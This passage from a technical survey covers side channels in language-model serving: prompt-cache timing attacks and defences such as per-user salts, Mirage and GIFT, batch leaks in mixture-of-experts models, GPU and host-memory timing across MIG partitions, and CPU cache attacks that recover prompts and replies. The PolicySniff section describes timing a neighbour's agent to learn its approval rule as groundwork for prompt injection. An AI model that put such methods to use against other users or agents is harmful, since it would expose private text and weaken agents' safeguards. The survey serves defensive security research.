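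Other users' requests add random delays that can hide the time saved by a cache hit. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested this on a vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model and real users. Abu Bakar divided the difference between the average times for hits and misses by how much the times varied. This figure fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began to send extra requests, and using four or eight programs made no clear further difference. On a model split across two GPUs, the figure fell from 3.42 to 0.51.

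In a separate series of tests, a cached prompt was faster than an uncached one in 69.5% of pairs under the server's normal traffic. With extra requests running about 60% of the time, this fell to 52.5%, barely above chance. An attacker who took the majority result of nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time under normal traffic, but only 56.2% under the heavier load. They would also have to clear the cache between measurements.

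Abu Bakar does not consider load a defence. The server kept reusing cached prompts, and the signal recovered slightly when the extra requests ran constantly. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive. An attacker can also wait for a quiet hour, when response times are clearer and the victim's prompt is likely to stay in the cache longer. PROMPTPEEK recovered long passages with up to about 200 simulated users, but with more users, new requests pushed victims' prompts out of memory too soon. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users produced less than one request a second.

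A timing attack that reads an unknown message token by token is therefore unlikely to work on a busy commercial service. A small company's internal server is at greater risk, since it may be quiet for much of the day and its users often know one another's prompt templates. A cache hit on a very long document is also easier to detect under load, because it can save seconds.

### Keeping users' cached prompts apart

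The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache, so an attacker can only get cache hits from their own earlier prompts. Gu and colleagues expected this to slow responses only slightly, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. Yan and Zhang found that separation increased the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on their 14-billion-parameter model. The slowdown depends on how much the users' prompts have in common. Personal chats may share little beyond a system prompt, but users of an application with pages of instructions share most of every prompt.

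Users can also share the same pool of memory without sharing blocks if the engine adds a secret value, called a salt, to each user's identifiers. Addagada proposes a defence called KVGov, which calculates the salt with HMAC, a standard method for hashing data with a secret key:

salt = HMAC(secret key, user's ID)

h₀ = H(salt ∥ first B tokens)

The symbol ∥ means that the engine joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. The engine uses each identifier to compute the next, so the salt changes them all. Even if the attacker sends the same prompt as the victim, the identifiers differ and the engine finds no match.

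According to Addagada, neither vLLM nor SGLang ties cached prompts to a user by default. vLLM accepts a salt with each request through a setting called "cache_salt", but the operator's gateway has to supply it because the engine has no information about who has logged in. If the gateway uses one salt for a whole application, the application's users can still test guesses about each other's prompts.

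A salt at the start of the prompt prevents all reuse between users, including reuse of public instructions. Addagada therefore suggests adding it only at the block where private text begins. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would save about 93% as much time as full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would save about 63% as much. Both figures are estimates from measurements of one model, and Addagada did not run this version. vLLM's setting only supports a salt at the start. The scheme also relies on someone correctly identifying where private text begins, since anything before the salt remains exposed.

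SafeKV automatically shares cached text that it classifies as harmless and isolates text that it classifies as sensitive. Abu Bakar quotes its developers as reporting that it blocked more than 94% of attacks on average and, on one very large model, added 11.74% to the time to first token, compared with 50.41% for separate caches. When Yan and Zhang tested SafeKV, at most 2% of attacks succeeded. However, a sensitive passage that it misclassifies as harmless has no protection. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, also propose selective isolation as a compromise between security and speed.

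A cruder compromise is to share cached text only in groups of several tokens. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, requiring four matching tokens instead of one cut the share of tokens the attacker recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and about doubled the number of requests needed per token. vLLM uses much larger blocks of 16 tokens, but they have the same weakness when the attacker knows the template.

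### Making hits look like misses

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's proposed defence, lets users share the cache but hides the time saved from anyone who seems to be guessing. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users seldom do. Mirage counts these continuations separately for each logged-in user. After the first continuation, it delays the replies so that nearly all hits and misses take equally long. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst. It also shuffles replies that arrive together, which blocks attacks based on their order.

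In tests on SGLang with three models, Mirage reduced the success rates of three attacks to between 0% and 0.4%. Ordinary users waited at most 1.5% longer than without a defence. For a sensitive prompt under attack, the delay rose from about 150 to 418 milliseconds. The GPU still reuses the cache while Mirage delays the reply, so at high load Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did.

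However, Mirage does not delay the first guess, so an attacker can still confirm one suspicion, such as whether anyone has asked about a certain account, with a single request. Someone with many verified accounts could make one such guess from each. Yan and Zhang reason that a single guess is unlikely to reveal an unknown secret, which is true when the attacker has to search for it. An operator can delay the first guess too, but then everyone waits about 417 milliseconds for a sensitive prompt and loses the benefit of the cache.

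### Tracking whose data is where

All of these defences assume that the engine keeps users' data apart, but a bug or a break-in can undo that separation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, used a known flaw in versions of vLLM before 0.8.0 to take control of the engine. They changed one function so that every request in a batch used the KV cache of the first. Two test users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and the model greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, so the usual security checks would not have detected the attack.

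GIFT prevents this by recording which user owns each region of GPU memory. It encrypts each user's tokens with a separate key, and the serving engine handles only the encrypted version. A small trusted program, the monitor, launches the GPU kernels and decrypts the tokens just before they go to the GPU. Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how each kernel moves data, so the monitor can update the ownership records without slowing the kernel down. The monitor detects any operation that would mix two users' data, and it encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

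This protection reduced token throughput by about 4% to 10.7%, with the higher figure for a version that also uses confidential computing. GIFT should catch the kind of mixing seen in the Cloudflare leak, in which the model read pages left by earlier users, although Shi and colleagues built it for vLLM and DistServe, not SGLang. GIFT does not address side channels, so an operator who shares cached prompts between users would still need one of the other defences.

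| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches, or a salt at the start of the prompt | Hits between users | Users who share an account or a salt | Median delay 44% to 46% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Salt where private text begins | Hits on private text | Private text before that point | About 7% of the time saved, by estimate, with 2,000 shared tokens |
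| SafeKV | Hits on text that it judges sensitive | Sensitive text that it misjudges | Delay 11.74% longer on one very large model |
| Mirage | Repeated guessing | The first guess | At most 1.5% for ordinary users; 418 instead of 150 milliseconds under attack |
| GIFT | Mixing of users' data by a faulty or hijacked engine | Timing and other side channels | About 4% to 10.7% fewer tokens processed |

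### Leaks between users in the same batch

Batching can also leak text when the engine works as intended. In most models, each user's reply depends only on that user's own tokens, even if the GPU processes many requests together, but some mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. One user's tokens can therefore displace another user's and change the other user's reply.

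*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to recover a victim's entire prompt. The attacker fills the batch so that an expert has room for only one more token. If the attacker guesses the victim's token correctly, the two tokens get the same score. The way the GPU software breaks the tie changes the attacker's own output, which confirms the guess. The attack took about 100 requests per token.

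The experiment used a two-layer version of the open model Mixtral with expert-choice routing, whereas Mixtral normally selects experts for each token. The attacker also had to share a batch with the victim's prompt repeatedly, which would be difficult on a public service. Separate caches would not stop this attack, because the leak happens while the GPU processes the two users' tokens together. An operator could prevent it by never mixing users in a batch, but would lose much of the efficiency that makes sharing a GPU worthwhile. A model that routes each token independently of the rest of the batch avoids the problem without that loss.

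## Timing signals between users of one GPU, with and without hardware partitions

An attacker whose programs share hardware with a language model can learn about it from timing, even if they share no memory or prompt cache. The attacker's programs sometimes have to wait while the model uses that hardware, and the length of the wait depends on what the model is doing. This section moves from time-slicing, where tenants share nearly the whole GPU, to tenants on separate GPUs. The attacks identified models, estimated lengths, or picked out which of a few known texts the victim was using, but none recovered the text of an unknown prompt or reply.

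### Measuring the neighbour's turn

When programs take turns on a GPU, each has to wait while the other runs. Kim and colleagues measure that wait in their attack, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. The attacker's GPU kernel is a single thread that runs an empty loop. It hardly uses the caches or memory, so nearly all of its delay comes from waiting for its turn.

Some GPU clocks stop during other programs' turns, so they can't measure how long a program waits for its own. The event timers in NVIDIA's programming tools keep counting, and any user can call them. Kim and colleagues used these to time loops of different lengths while a steady workload ran on the same GPU. Loops shorter than about 2.1 milliseconds took as long as they did alone, while longer ones took noticeably more time. This showed that the GPU gives each program at most about 2 milliseconds per turn.

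A loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds therefore runs for about 2.1, waits for the neighbour's turn, and then runs for the remaining 0.4. The timer shows:

measured time ≈ 2.5 ms for the loop + the neighbour's turn + 0.2 ms of overhead

A reading of 3.2 milliseconds means the neighbour's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. The attacker repeats the loop to record many of the neighbour's turns. Different programs produce different patterns of turns, and a classifier trained on examples can recognize them.

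Kim and colleagues identified which image network a neighbour was training with an F1 score of 94.4%, averaged over three consumer GPUs. Training repeats the same calculations many times, which gives the attacker many chances to observe them. The same method identified which of 200 websites a neighbour was opening in Chrome about 92% of the time. They did not test it on conversations with a language model.

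Other tenants' work makes the pattern harder to read. The F1 score averaged 86% with one to three extra programs on the GPU if the same number had been running when the attacker collected the training examples. When the number differed, the score averaged 68% and fell as low as 50%.

Making the event timers less precise would hinder the attack, but an attacker might find another clock. Kim and colleagues also suggest giving every tenant turns of equal length, so that the wait no longer depends on the victim's work. They don't estimate the overhead, but the GPU would be idle whenever a tenant finished early. MPS removes this signal between ordinary computing programs by letting them run at the same time instead of taking turns. Graphics programs still take turns with the rest, and tenants who run at the same time can affect each other in other ways.

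NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told Kim and colleagues that such attacks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with highly sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing to keep untrusted programs off their share of the GPU.

### Inferring how an agent has been instructed

An agent is a language model that acts for its user through tools, for example by sending messages or deleting files. The operator may tell it in the system prompt to ask for approval before any consequential step, or to go ahead without asking. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the time-slicing attack to find out which of these instructions a neighbour's agent had received.

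The attacker times the agent as it processes a task whose wording is the same under both settings. By then, the engine has already stored the instruction in the KV cache. Each token of the task attends to the cached instruction, which changes the model's internal calculations. In a mixture-of-experts model, this also changes which experts the model selects. The software in the experiment ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work, so a different selection could take a different amount of time. In one series of tests, the agent processed its tasks about 83 milliseconds faster on average when it had to ask for approval.

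The largest test covered 120 scenarios, including requests to delete files, disclose information and change permissions. For actions that the user had not approved, the attacker identified the instruction with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.82% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so the timing revealed an instruction that the agent's visible behaviour did not.

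This could help someone plan a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read. An agent that acts without asking is a better target, but the attacker still needs a way to get the agent to read the instructions.

The attacker in these tests already knew the model, both possible instructions, every task and the order of the requests, and had timed both settings on the same tasks beforehand. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third tenant was using the same part of the GPU.

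The attack also raised the agent's median processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the attacker paused for 5 milliseconds between measurements, the time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. An operator who monitors response times would probably notice the attack without pauses, but might blame the slowdown on another user's normal workload.

One defence is to remove the approval rule from the prompt and have a separate, trusted program apply it to each action the model proposes. In a controlled comparison, this suppressed the timing signal without changing the decisions. The program needs reliable information about what each action does and what the user has authorized, which is hard to provide for an agent that can use many tools freely. Timing should also vary less in engines that process the selected experts together, in a fixed sequence of GPU kernels.

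When Fu and colleagues put the attacker in a different MIG instance, the attack failed, and they could not even detect that the agent was active.

### How memory barriers cross MIG's partitions

MIG thus blocks attacks that rely on tenants taking turns on the GPU, as NVIDIA's advice implies, but Gu and colleagues found another signal that crosses its boundaries. They first tested the separate parts of the L2 cache and found that one tenant's ordinary reads and writes never pushed out another tenant's data. The only exception came when a program shut down its GPU context, which emptied every instance's cache, but this happens too rarely to reveal much about a running model.

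They then looked for subtler effects. In one instance, they ran a GPU kernel that did nothing but count, and recorded its cache activity with NVIDIA's profiler. When a program in another instance repeatedly launched GPU kernels, the profiler's count of memory barrier requests rose from about 1,000 to about 42,000.

A memory barrier makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. NVIDIA's driver appears to issue barriers each time a program launches a GPU kernel. These barriers take effect in the cache partitions of all instances, including those of other tenants.

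An ordinary tenant can't normally use the profiler, so the attacker has to detect barriers by timing. Barriers slow other tenants' reads slightly, but for ordinary reads the delay varied too much to be useful. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a stricter kind of read, apparently meant for programs that need their memory operations in a definite order. The delay for these reads was much steadier. The attacker issues thousands of them at once and measures how long they take. While another tenant is launching GPU kernels, they take about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 clock cycles on top of 1,570.

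To find out how much information can pass this way, Gu and colleagues built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs signal to each other across a boundary that should separate them. One program launched GPU kernels to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. The channel carried up to 1,570 bits per second, or up to 770 when two other programs were each launching 3,000 kernels a second.

Earlier attacks on MIG were less suited to spying on language models in use. One exploited a store of memory addresses that MIG did not partition on Ampere GPUs, but it worked only while the victim was loading a model. Others timed PCIe traffic, which is light when the whole model fits in GPU memory and the victim is only generating text.

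### What GPU kernel launches reveal about a chat

A language model launches a GPU kernel for each small step of its work, such as multiplying two matrices. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, launched about 19,000 kernels in one test run. Some steps take longer than others, so the timing of the launches depends on the model's design. Gu and colleagues sampled the delay every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier identified which of 20 models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.28% when the prompts varied. The largest model had about three billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chat service.

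GPU kernel launches are also further apart in prefill than in decode, because each prefill kernel processes the whole prompt and runs for longer. In decode, the launches follow each other quickly, and the attacker sees a stronger delay. The attacker can therefore tell when the model starts and stops writing, and can estimate the reply's length from the time between. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the attacker found the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of cases.

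Prompt lengths were harder to measure, because each extra token adds very little time to prefill. The attacker could estimate them only to within about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. On Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was so short that estimating prompt length was very difficult.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether timing could identify the prompt itself. They ran 20 known prompts, all with the same number of tokens, on a small mixture-of-experts model. The model routed different numbers of tokens to each expert depending on the prompt, which changed the timing, and a classifier could tell the prompts apart with an F1 score of 99%. The attacker had recorded the timing of all 20 prompts beforehand, so the signal can identify a prompt from a short known list, but the test gives no reason to think that it can reveal an unfamiliar one.

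The length attack assumes that the victim's model handles one request at a time. If it handles several at once, the attacker may see replies end but can't tell which prompt each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for lightly loaded models, where single requests are common. That is plausible for a personal assistant, but less so for an engine that many people use at the same time.

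The attack worked on the H100 and H200, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, but not on the older Ampere A30 and A100, where launching a GPU kernel did not trigger barriers. Two cooperating programs could still signal to each other on the Ampere cards, because a program can issue barriers deliberately. An Ampere user might also be exposed if their program often copies data between host and GPU memory, because those copies do trigger barriers. Changing the driver version made no difference on either generation.

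A tenant can hide the signal by renting a second MIG instance and issuing barriers from it at random, but this means paying for an instance that does no useful work. Issuing the extra barriers from the model's own instance avoids that expense but slows the model considerably. The tenant can also merge many short GPU kernels into a few long ones, which leaves fewer launches to detect and can make the model faster. However, merging kernels takes a lot of engineering, and much of the code may be in closed NVIDIA libraries that the tenant can't change.

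Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any planned fix for Hopper GPUs, but said that its newer Blackwell generation isolates MIG instances more strongly, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. AMD's MI300X GPU can be divided in a similar way. Gu and colleagues had no MI300X to test, but AMD did its own investigation of the attack and planned to advise customers to keep following its usual guidance on side channels.

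### Page counters and a shared driver on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module combines a 72-core processor with a Hopper GPU. A fast connection lets the GPU use host memory directly, which helps when a long conversation's KV cache no longer fits in the GPU's own memory. Host memory is slower, so the GPU counts its accesses to each region. After 256 accesses to a region, it notifies the driver, which moves the busy page into GPU memory.

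*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that MIG does not divide this system. All instances share the same 256 counters and, when tenants use containers, the same driver. Both the counters and the driver can leak information.

To use the counters, the attacker accesses one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few accesses. Normally the page then moves. If it doesn't, a neighbour's activity has taken over the counter during the pause, and the count has restarted from zero. The attack identified, with an F1 score of about 94%, which of ten test programs a neighbour was running. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues had first changed those programs to use the kind of memory the counters track.

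The driver gives a broader signal. Once a page reaches 256 accesses, the attacker keeps reading it and counts how many more reads it takes before the page moves. The count is usually 20 to 30 when no one else is active, and higher when the driver is busy with a neighbour's requests. The method also works on tenants who aren't using the GPU, because their programs can delay the same driver when they allocate or release memory.

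With this second method, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%. When they trained a classifier on a machine at one provider and used it on a machine at another, it was right 72% of the time. An attacker could therefore train the classifier on another provider's machine, though it would be less accurate.

They also estimated how many tokens a neighbour's model had processed, counting the prompt and reply together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used only 20 prompts, run one at a time on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The attacker measured the time from the start of the victim's GPU process to a burst of driver activity at the end. A serving engine keeps its process running between chats, so it may not provide such clear markers.

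NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse and said that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. They add that in machines with several Grace Hopper modules, tenants can still delay each other through the driver and memory operations.

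This answers NVIDIA's point about NVLink but not its point that the leak is coarse, which fits the results so far. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect finer attacks, though. If the attacker's page and the victim's share a counter, the attacker could estimate the number of the victim's memory accesses to within 5%. The attacker would still need some way to connect that number to the text.

A full fix would give each MIG instance its own counters, which requires new hardware, and keep tenants from delaying each other in the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the one in Grace Hopper. The delay might also reappear in the program that manages the virtual GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues did not measure the overhead of either change.

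### Address translations left between virtual machines' turns

On most virtual GPUs, VMs take turns of some milliseconds, so their programs never run at the same time. An attacker therefore can't watch the victim compete for a cache or a connection, and needs some state that the victim changes during its turn and that stays changed until the attacker's next turn.

Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address lookups that saves the GPU from searching its page tables each time. Their attack has three steps:

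1. During its own turn, the attacker fills the TLB with lookups for its own memory.
2. During the victim's turn, the victim's lookups replace some of them.
3. When the attacker's turn comes round again, it reads the same memory and times each access. A slow access means that the victim has replaced that lookup.

The pattern of replaced lookups depends on which memory the victim used. The pattern is easier to recognize on a virtual GPU because a program there gets the same virtual addresses every time it runs, while an ordinary GPU can randomize them.

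The main difficulty was having enough memory to fill the TLB. Each entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, and lookups that compete for the same group of entries are spread widely over memory. Virtual GPUs give ordinary computing programs pages of 2 MB, so one entry covers 32 MB. On the NVIDIA A10, a common card for this kind of service, the attacker would need:

32 MB per entry × 8 entries per group × 256 groups = 64 GB

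A VM with a share of an A10 usually gets only 4 to 12 GB. Jin and colleagues found that memory requested through a graphics interface has pages of only 64 KB, and that a computing program can use this memory. With these smaller pages, one entry covers 1 MB, which reduces the requirement to 2 GB.

Jin and colleagues used the attack to detect hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2 and to identify websites another user was visiting on a virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy. They did not target language models. They name Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as providers that rent out VMs with shared virtual GPUs. The attacker needs no special privilege beyond control of their own VM, but that VM must be on the victim's GPU.

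NVIDIA decided the problem was not a bug and lifted its embargo on the research in March 2025. It told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would separate tenants' TLB entries better. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA document that describes the TLB side channel as mitigated on Hopper GPUs. Giving each VM its own Hopper MIG instance should therefore prevent this attack. MIG does not support the usual graphics interfaces, which virtual desktops need but language models do not.

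### Tenants on separate GPUs

Tenants who each have a whole GPU can still affect one another through the connections between GPUs and through the host. In the NVBleed attack, a tenant who installed an older driver could read activity counters for NVLink and learn about graphics on a neighbour's GPU. Operators can avoid this by not linking the GPUs of different tenants. Attacks that measure delays on NVLink have to fill the connection with traffic, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues consider harder on newer, faster versions.

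*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no link between the GPUs. The attacker uses one GPU to repeatedly read a small area of the attacker's own host memory, and times the reads. When a victim's GPU writes to host memory, the two GPUs compete for the same memory controller, the hardware that handles requests to a group of memory chips, and the attacker's reads take slightly longer.

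The delay depends mostly on how many different pages the victim writes to. At a steady 4 GB per second, writing repeatedly to the same small area had almost no effect, while spreading the writes over a large area delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which has to look up each page before the GPU can write to it. It caches recent lookups, but when there are too many pages to cache, it has to read its tables from host memory, which adds to the load on the controller. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. Leaving it off is a poor defence, though, because that would make it easier to take over the host with Rowhammer.

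A language model leaks through this channel only if its GPU writes to host memory steadily. That can happen when the model is too large for the GPU and the operator keeps part of it in host memory. Song and colleagues tested five such models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the attacker's estimates of reply length and the true lengths was at least 0.95 when Song and colleagues set the lengths, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put every reply in the right order.

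These figures also leave out failed attempts. With the three larger models, the attacker separated one request from the next in only six of nine attempts. The attacker could not separate requests less than about a second apart, or requests that the model handled at the same time. The timing method usually sorted replies into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was.

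The same durations sometimes showed whether the model had refused a request. Balanced accuracy reached 95.5% on one small model that gave short refusals. On a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, it was 65% and 82% in two attempts, and a third attempt failed. The method did not work on Mistral 7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length, and it was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B.

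Song and colleagues also attacked a typical commercial setup, in which vLLM uses a program called LMCache to keep part of its KV cache in host memory. They could not distinguish an active model from an idle one in any of the four configurations they tried, including one with 48 requests at a time. This setup writes to host memory in short bursts, and its average traffic is low. The attack is therefore a concern mainly for operators whose models are too large for their GPUs.

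The best defence is to place tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers, though this limits where an operator can place each job. In a server with two processors, a victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. The victim can also write constantly to a large area of memory, so that its activity always looks the same. In a controlled test, writing to 256 MB left the attacker doing no better than guessing, but this takes up memory bandwidth, and Song and colleagues did not measure how much it would slow a real service.

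### What a length gives away

Three of these attacks estimated lengths, each under different conditions.

| Attack | What attacker and victim shared | Victim's model | What the attacker estimated | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | An H100, with separate MIG instances | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Exact reply length in 97.4% of cases; prompt length to within about 15 tokens | One request at a time |
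| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | A Grace Hopper module, with separate MIG instances | Gemma 3 1B | Prompt and reply together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens | One request at a time |
| Song and colleagues | A server, with separate GPUs | Five models with up to 14 billion parameters | Order of reply lengths, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 for natural replies | Model partly in host memory; pauses between requests |

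Gu and colleagues cite earlier research on how the lengths of a prompt and its reply can together suggest what a user is doing. A request for a summary usually has a long prompt and a short reply, while a request to write something new has a short prompt and a long reply. The lengths indicate the kind of task more than its subject. A 1,500-token prompt with an 80-token reply may well be a summary, but the text summarized could be a medical record or a novel. An attacker who has only the sum of the two lengths, as on Grace Hopper, learns even less, because both kinds of task can produce the same total.

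An attacker can learn more from a length if they already have a list of possible texts. Suppose an attacker knows that a colleague has uploaded one of 200 documents, whose lengths are spread evenly between 500 and 2,000 tokens. If the attacker could measure the prompt's length to within a 15-token window, about two documents would fit. Gu and colleagues did not test this, and their accuracy might not hold for long prompts. Reply length could likewise distinguish a brief refusal from a full answer, or one standard customer service reply from another.

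When an engine handles many requests together, an attacker has a much harder time assigning a length to any one user. A busy shared engine therefore gives its users some protection against these attacks that a private model on its own MIG instance does not, but it may expose them to cache-hit timing attacks instead.

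## Recovering text from the processor's caches

Timing can reveal words as well as lengths when the attacker shares a processor with a language model. For every token, the program running the model looks up that token's own entry in a table. An attacker who can tell which entry the program has just read knows, at least roughly, which token it was.

The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts processing a token by fetching its row. It does this for every token of the prompt, and for nearly every token of the reply because it takes each new token back in before producing the next. A separate table holds each token's text. The program uses this table for detokenization, which turns the model's output back into text, so accesses to it reveal only the reply.

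Detokenization normally runs on the processor. Fetching an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, so many programs for personal computers do that on the processor too, even when the GPU runs the rest of the model.

### How a cache reveals a word

A processor's caches keep copies of recently used data, which the processor can read much faster than data in main memory. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 clock cycles for a cache read and about 370 for a main memory read. One program can't read another's memory, but it can time its own reads, and those times depend on how the other program has used a cache they share.

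Suppose a model knows only six tokens and is writing "I have a fever". The table shows the moment when it looks up "fever".

| Token | Time the attacker needs to read its row | Cache set its row belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| I | 370 cycles | A |
| have | 370 cycles | B |
| a | 370 cycles | C |
| cold | 370 cycles | A |
| fever | 100 cycles | B |
| . | 370 cycles | C |

In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker and the victim use the same physical copy of the table. This is common because an operating system usually keeps only one copy of a file in memory when two programs open it. The attacker first removes all six rows from the cache, which any program may do. After the victim's lookup, the attacker times a read of each row. Only the row for "fever" is fast to read, so the victim must have just fetched it. The attacker repeats this for every token.

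Prime+Probe works without shared memory. A cache consists of sets, and data from a given address can go into only one of them. The attacker fills sets A, B and C with its own data, waits for the victim's lookup, and reads its own data again. Reads from set B are slow because the row for "fever" has pushed out some of the attacker's data. The row for "have" also goes into set B, so the attacker learns only that the token was "have" or "fever".

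Over the sentence, the attacker sees A, B, C, B. With two candidates for each position, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences, but only "I have a fever" is a normal sentence. Real attacks use a language model to choose the sequence. There are also far more candidates in practice, since a small cache with 64 sets and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens leaves about 500 tokens for each set.

### Watching the embedding table through a shared file

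In *I Know What You Said* (USENIX Security 2025), Gao, Hu and colleagues used Flush+Reload to recover both prompts and replies. Their spy is an ordinary program that runs on the victim's computer and can read the model file. It never sends the victim's model a prompt and needs no earlier recordings of it.

Recent Intel processors load data into the cache before a program requests it. This prefetching filled the cache with rows that the victim had not used, and a standard attack produced about 5.6 million false hits a second. Gao and colleagues avoided most of them by disguising the spy's list of addresses. To correct the remaining errors, they relied on the model producing tokens at a steady rate, about 100 a second in one test. A hit that falls between the expected times is probably false, and no hit at an expected time means that the spy missed a token. They trained a language model on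 simulated recordings to delete the false tokens and fill in the missing ones.

Prompts are harder to recover because the engine looks up many of their tokens at once, in no predictable order. The spy gets jumbled words and uses another language model to put them in order, with the recovered reply as context.

The recovered replies were 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar, measured by the edits needed to correct them. These prompts averaged only 24 tokens, and similarity was 32% to 34% for one set of prompts with about 180 to 210 tokens.

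Gao and colleagues also report that the attack revealed the meaning of 99.9% of prompts, but much of that meaning comes from the reply. A language model given only the recovered reply inferred the meaning of 95.8% of prompts, compared with 99.7% with the cache data. The cache data helped more with the exact wording, raising the similarity to the original prompt from 55.2% to 76.2%. That matters for names and other details that a reply may not repeat. In one case, the attack recovered "freddy krueger", a name that did not appear in its training data.

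Adiletta and Sunar also used Flush+Reload, but they did not use a language model to repair the result. Their spy program checked one row after another, and the running model soon pushed each row out of the cache again. If the spy program watched too many tokens, it returned to each row too late to detect a hit. The best compromise was to watch about 200 tokens at a time.

For ordinary English, the attacker watched for the words that are most common in film scripts and caught up to about 40% of a reply's tokens. Those were words such as "and" and "the", so the attacker learned much less than 40% of the meaning.

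The method worked better on API keys, the random codes that programs use to log in to online services. The keys in the test contained only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so their tokens came from a fairly small part of the vocabulary. A spy that watched 200 tokens got 80% of a key the first time it appeared, but needed 18 appearances to get all of it. A spy that watched 400 tokens needed nine. Someone who asks a model to revise the same code several times could easily expose a key in it that often.

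Researchers disagree about where the embedding lookup takes place. Adiletta and Sunar suspected that the GPU did it and that NVIDIA's unified memory kept a matching copy within the processor's reach. Gao and colleagues found a simpler explanation: llama.cpp, which both teams attacked, does the lookup on the processor by default. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues argue in *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) that the embedding table stays on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there. That is not true of all software, since Gao and colleagues' attack worked on nine of the ten programs they tested with default settings and a GPU in use. It failed on Hugging Face Transformers, which did the lookup on the GPU.

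### Watching tokens turn back into text

Weiss and colleagues attacked detokenization instead, so their attack did not depend on where the embedding table was. Each program keeps its text table in private memory, which rules out Flush+Reload, so the researchers used Prime+Probe on the L1 cache. This is the smallest and fastest cache, and it serves a single processor core, so the attacker has to run on the same core as the victim. Hyper-threading makes this possible by letting two programs use one core at the same time, and most consumer computers have it on by default.

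A single measurement identified the right token in less than 1% of cases. To reduce the noise, the attacker needs to measure at exactly the right moment, and can find it by using Flush+Reload on the detokenization code, which is usually in a library that the operating system shares between programs. This detected 97.66% of detokenization calls, with no false alarms. The attacker then measured the cache for about 15 microseconds and sorted the result into one of 64 groups of similar patterns. A language model then translated the sequence of groups into text.

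The attacker also has to learn which patterns belong to which tokens by sending its own prompts to the same running server. This took about six minutes with 250 prompts asking the model to repeat chosen words, or three hours with 7,650 ordinary prompts. The patterns change when the server restarts.

A language model rated the recovered text as having the same meaning as the original for 57% to 93% of complete replies in ordinary language, depending on the computer, software, target model and kind of text. Text from Llama 3 was harder to recover than text from Phi-3-mini because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, which puts more tokens in each cache set.

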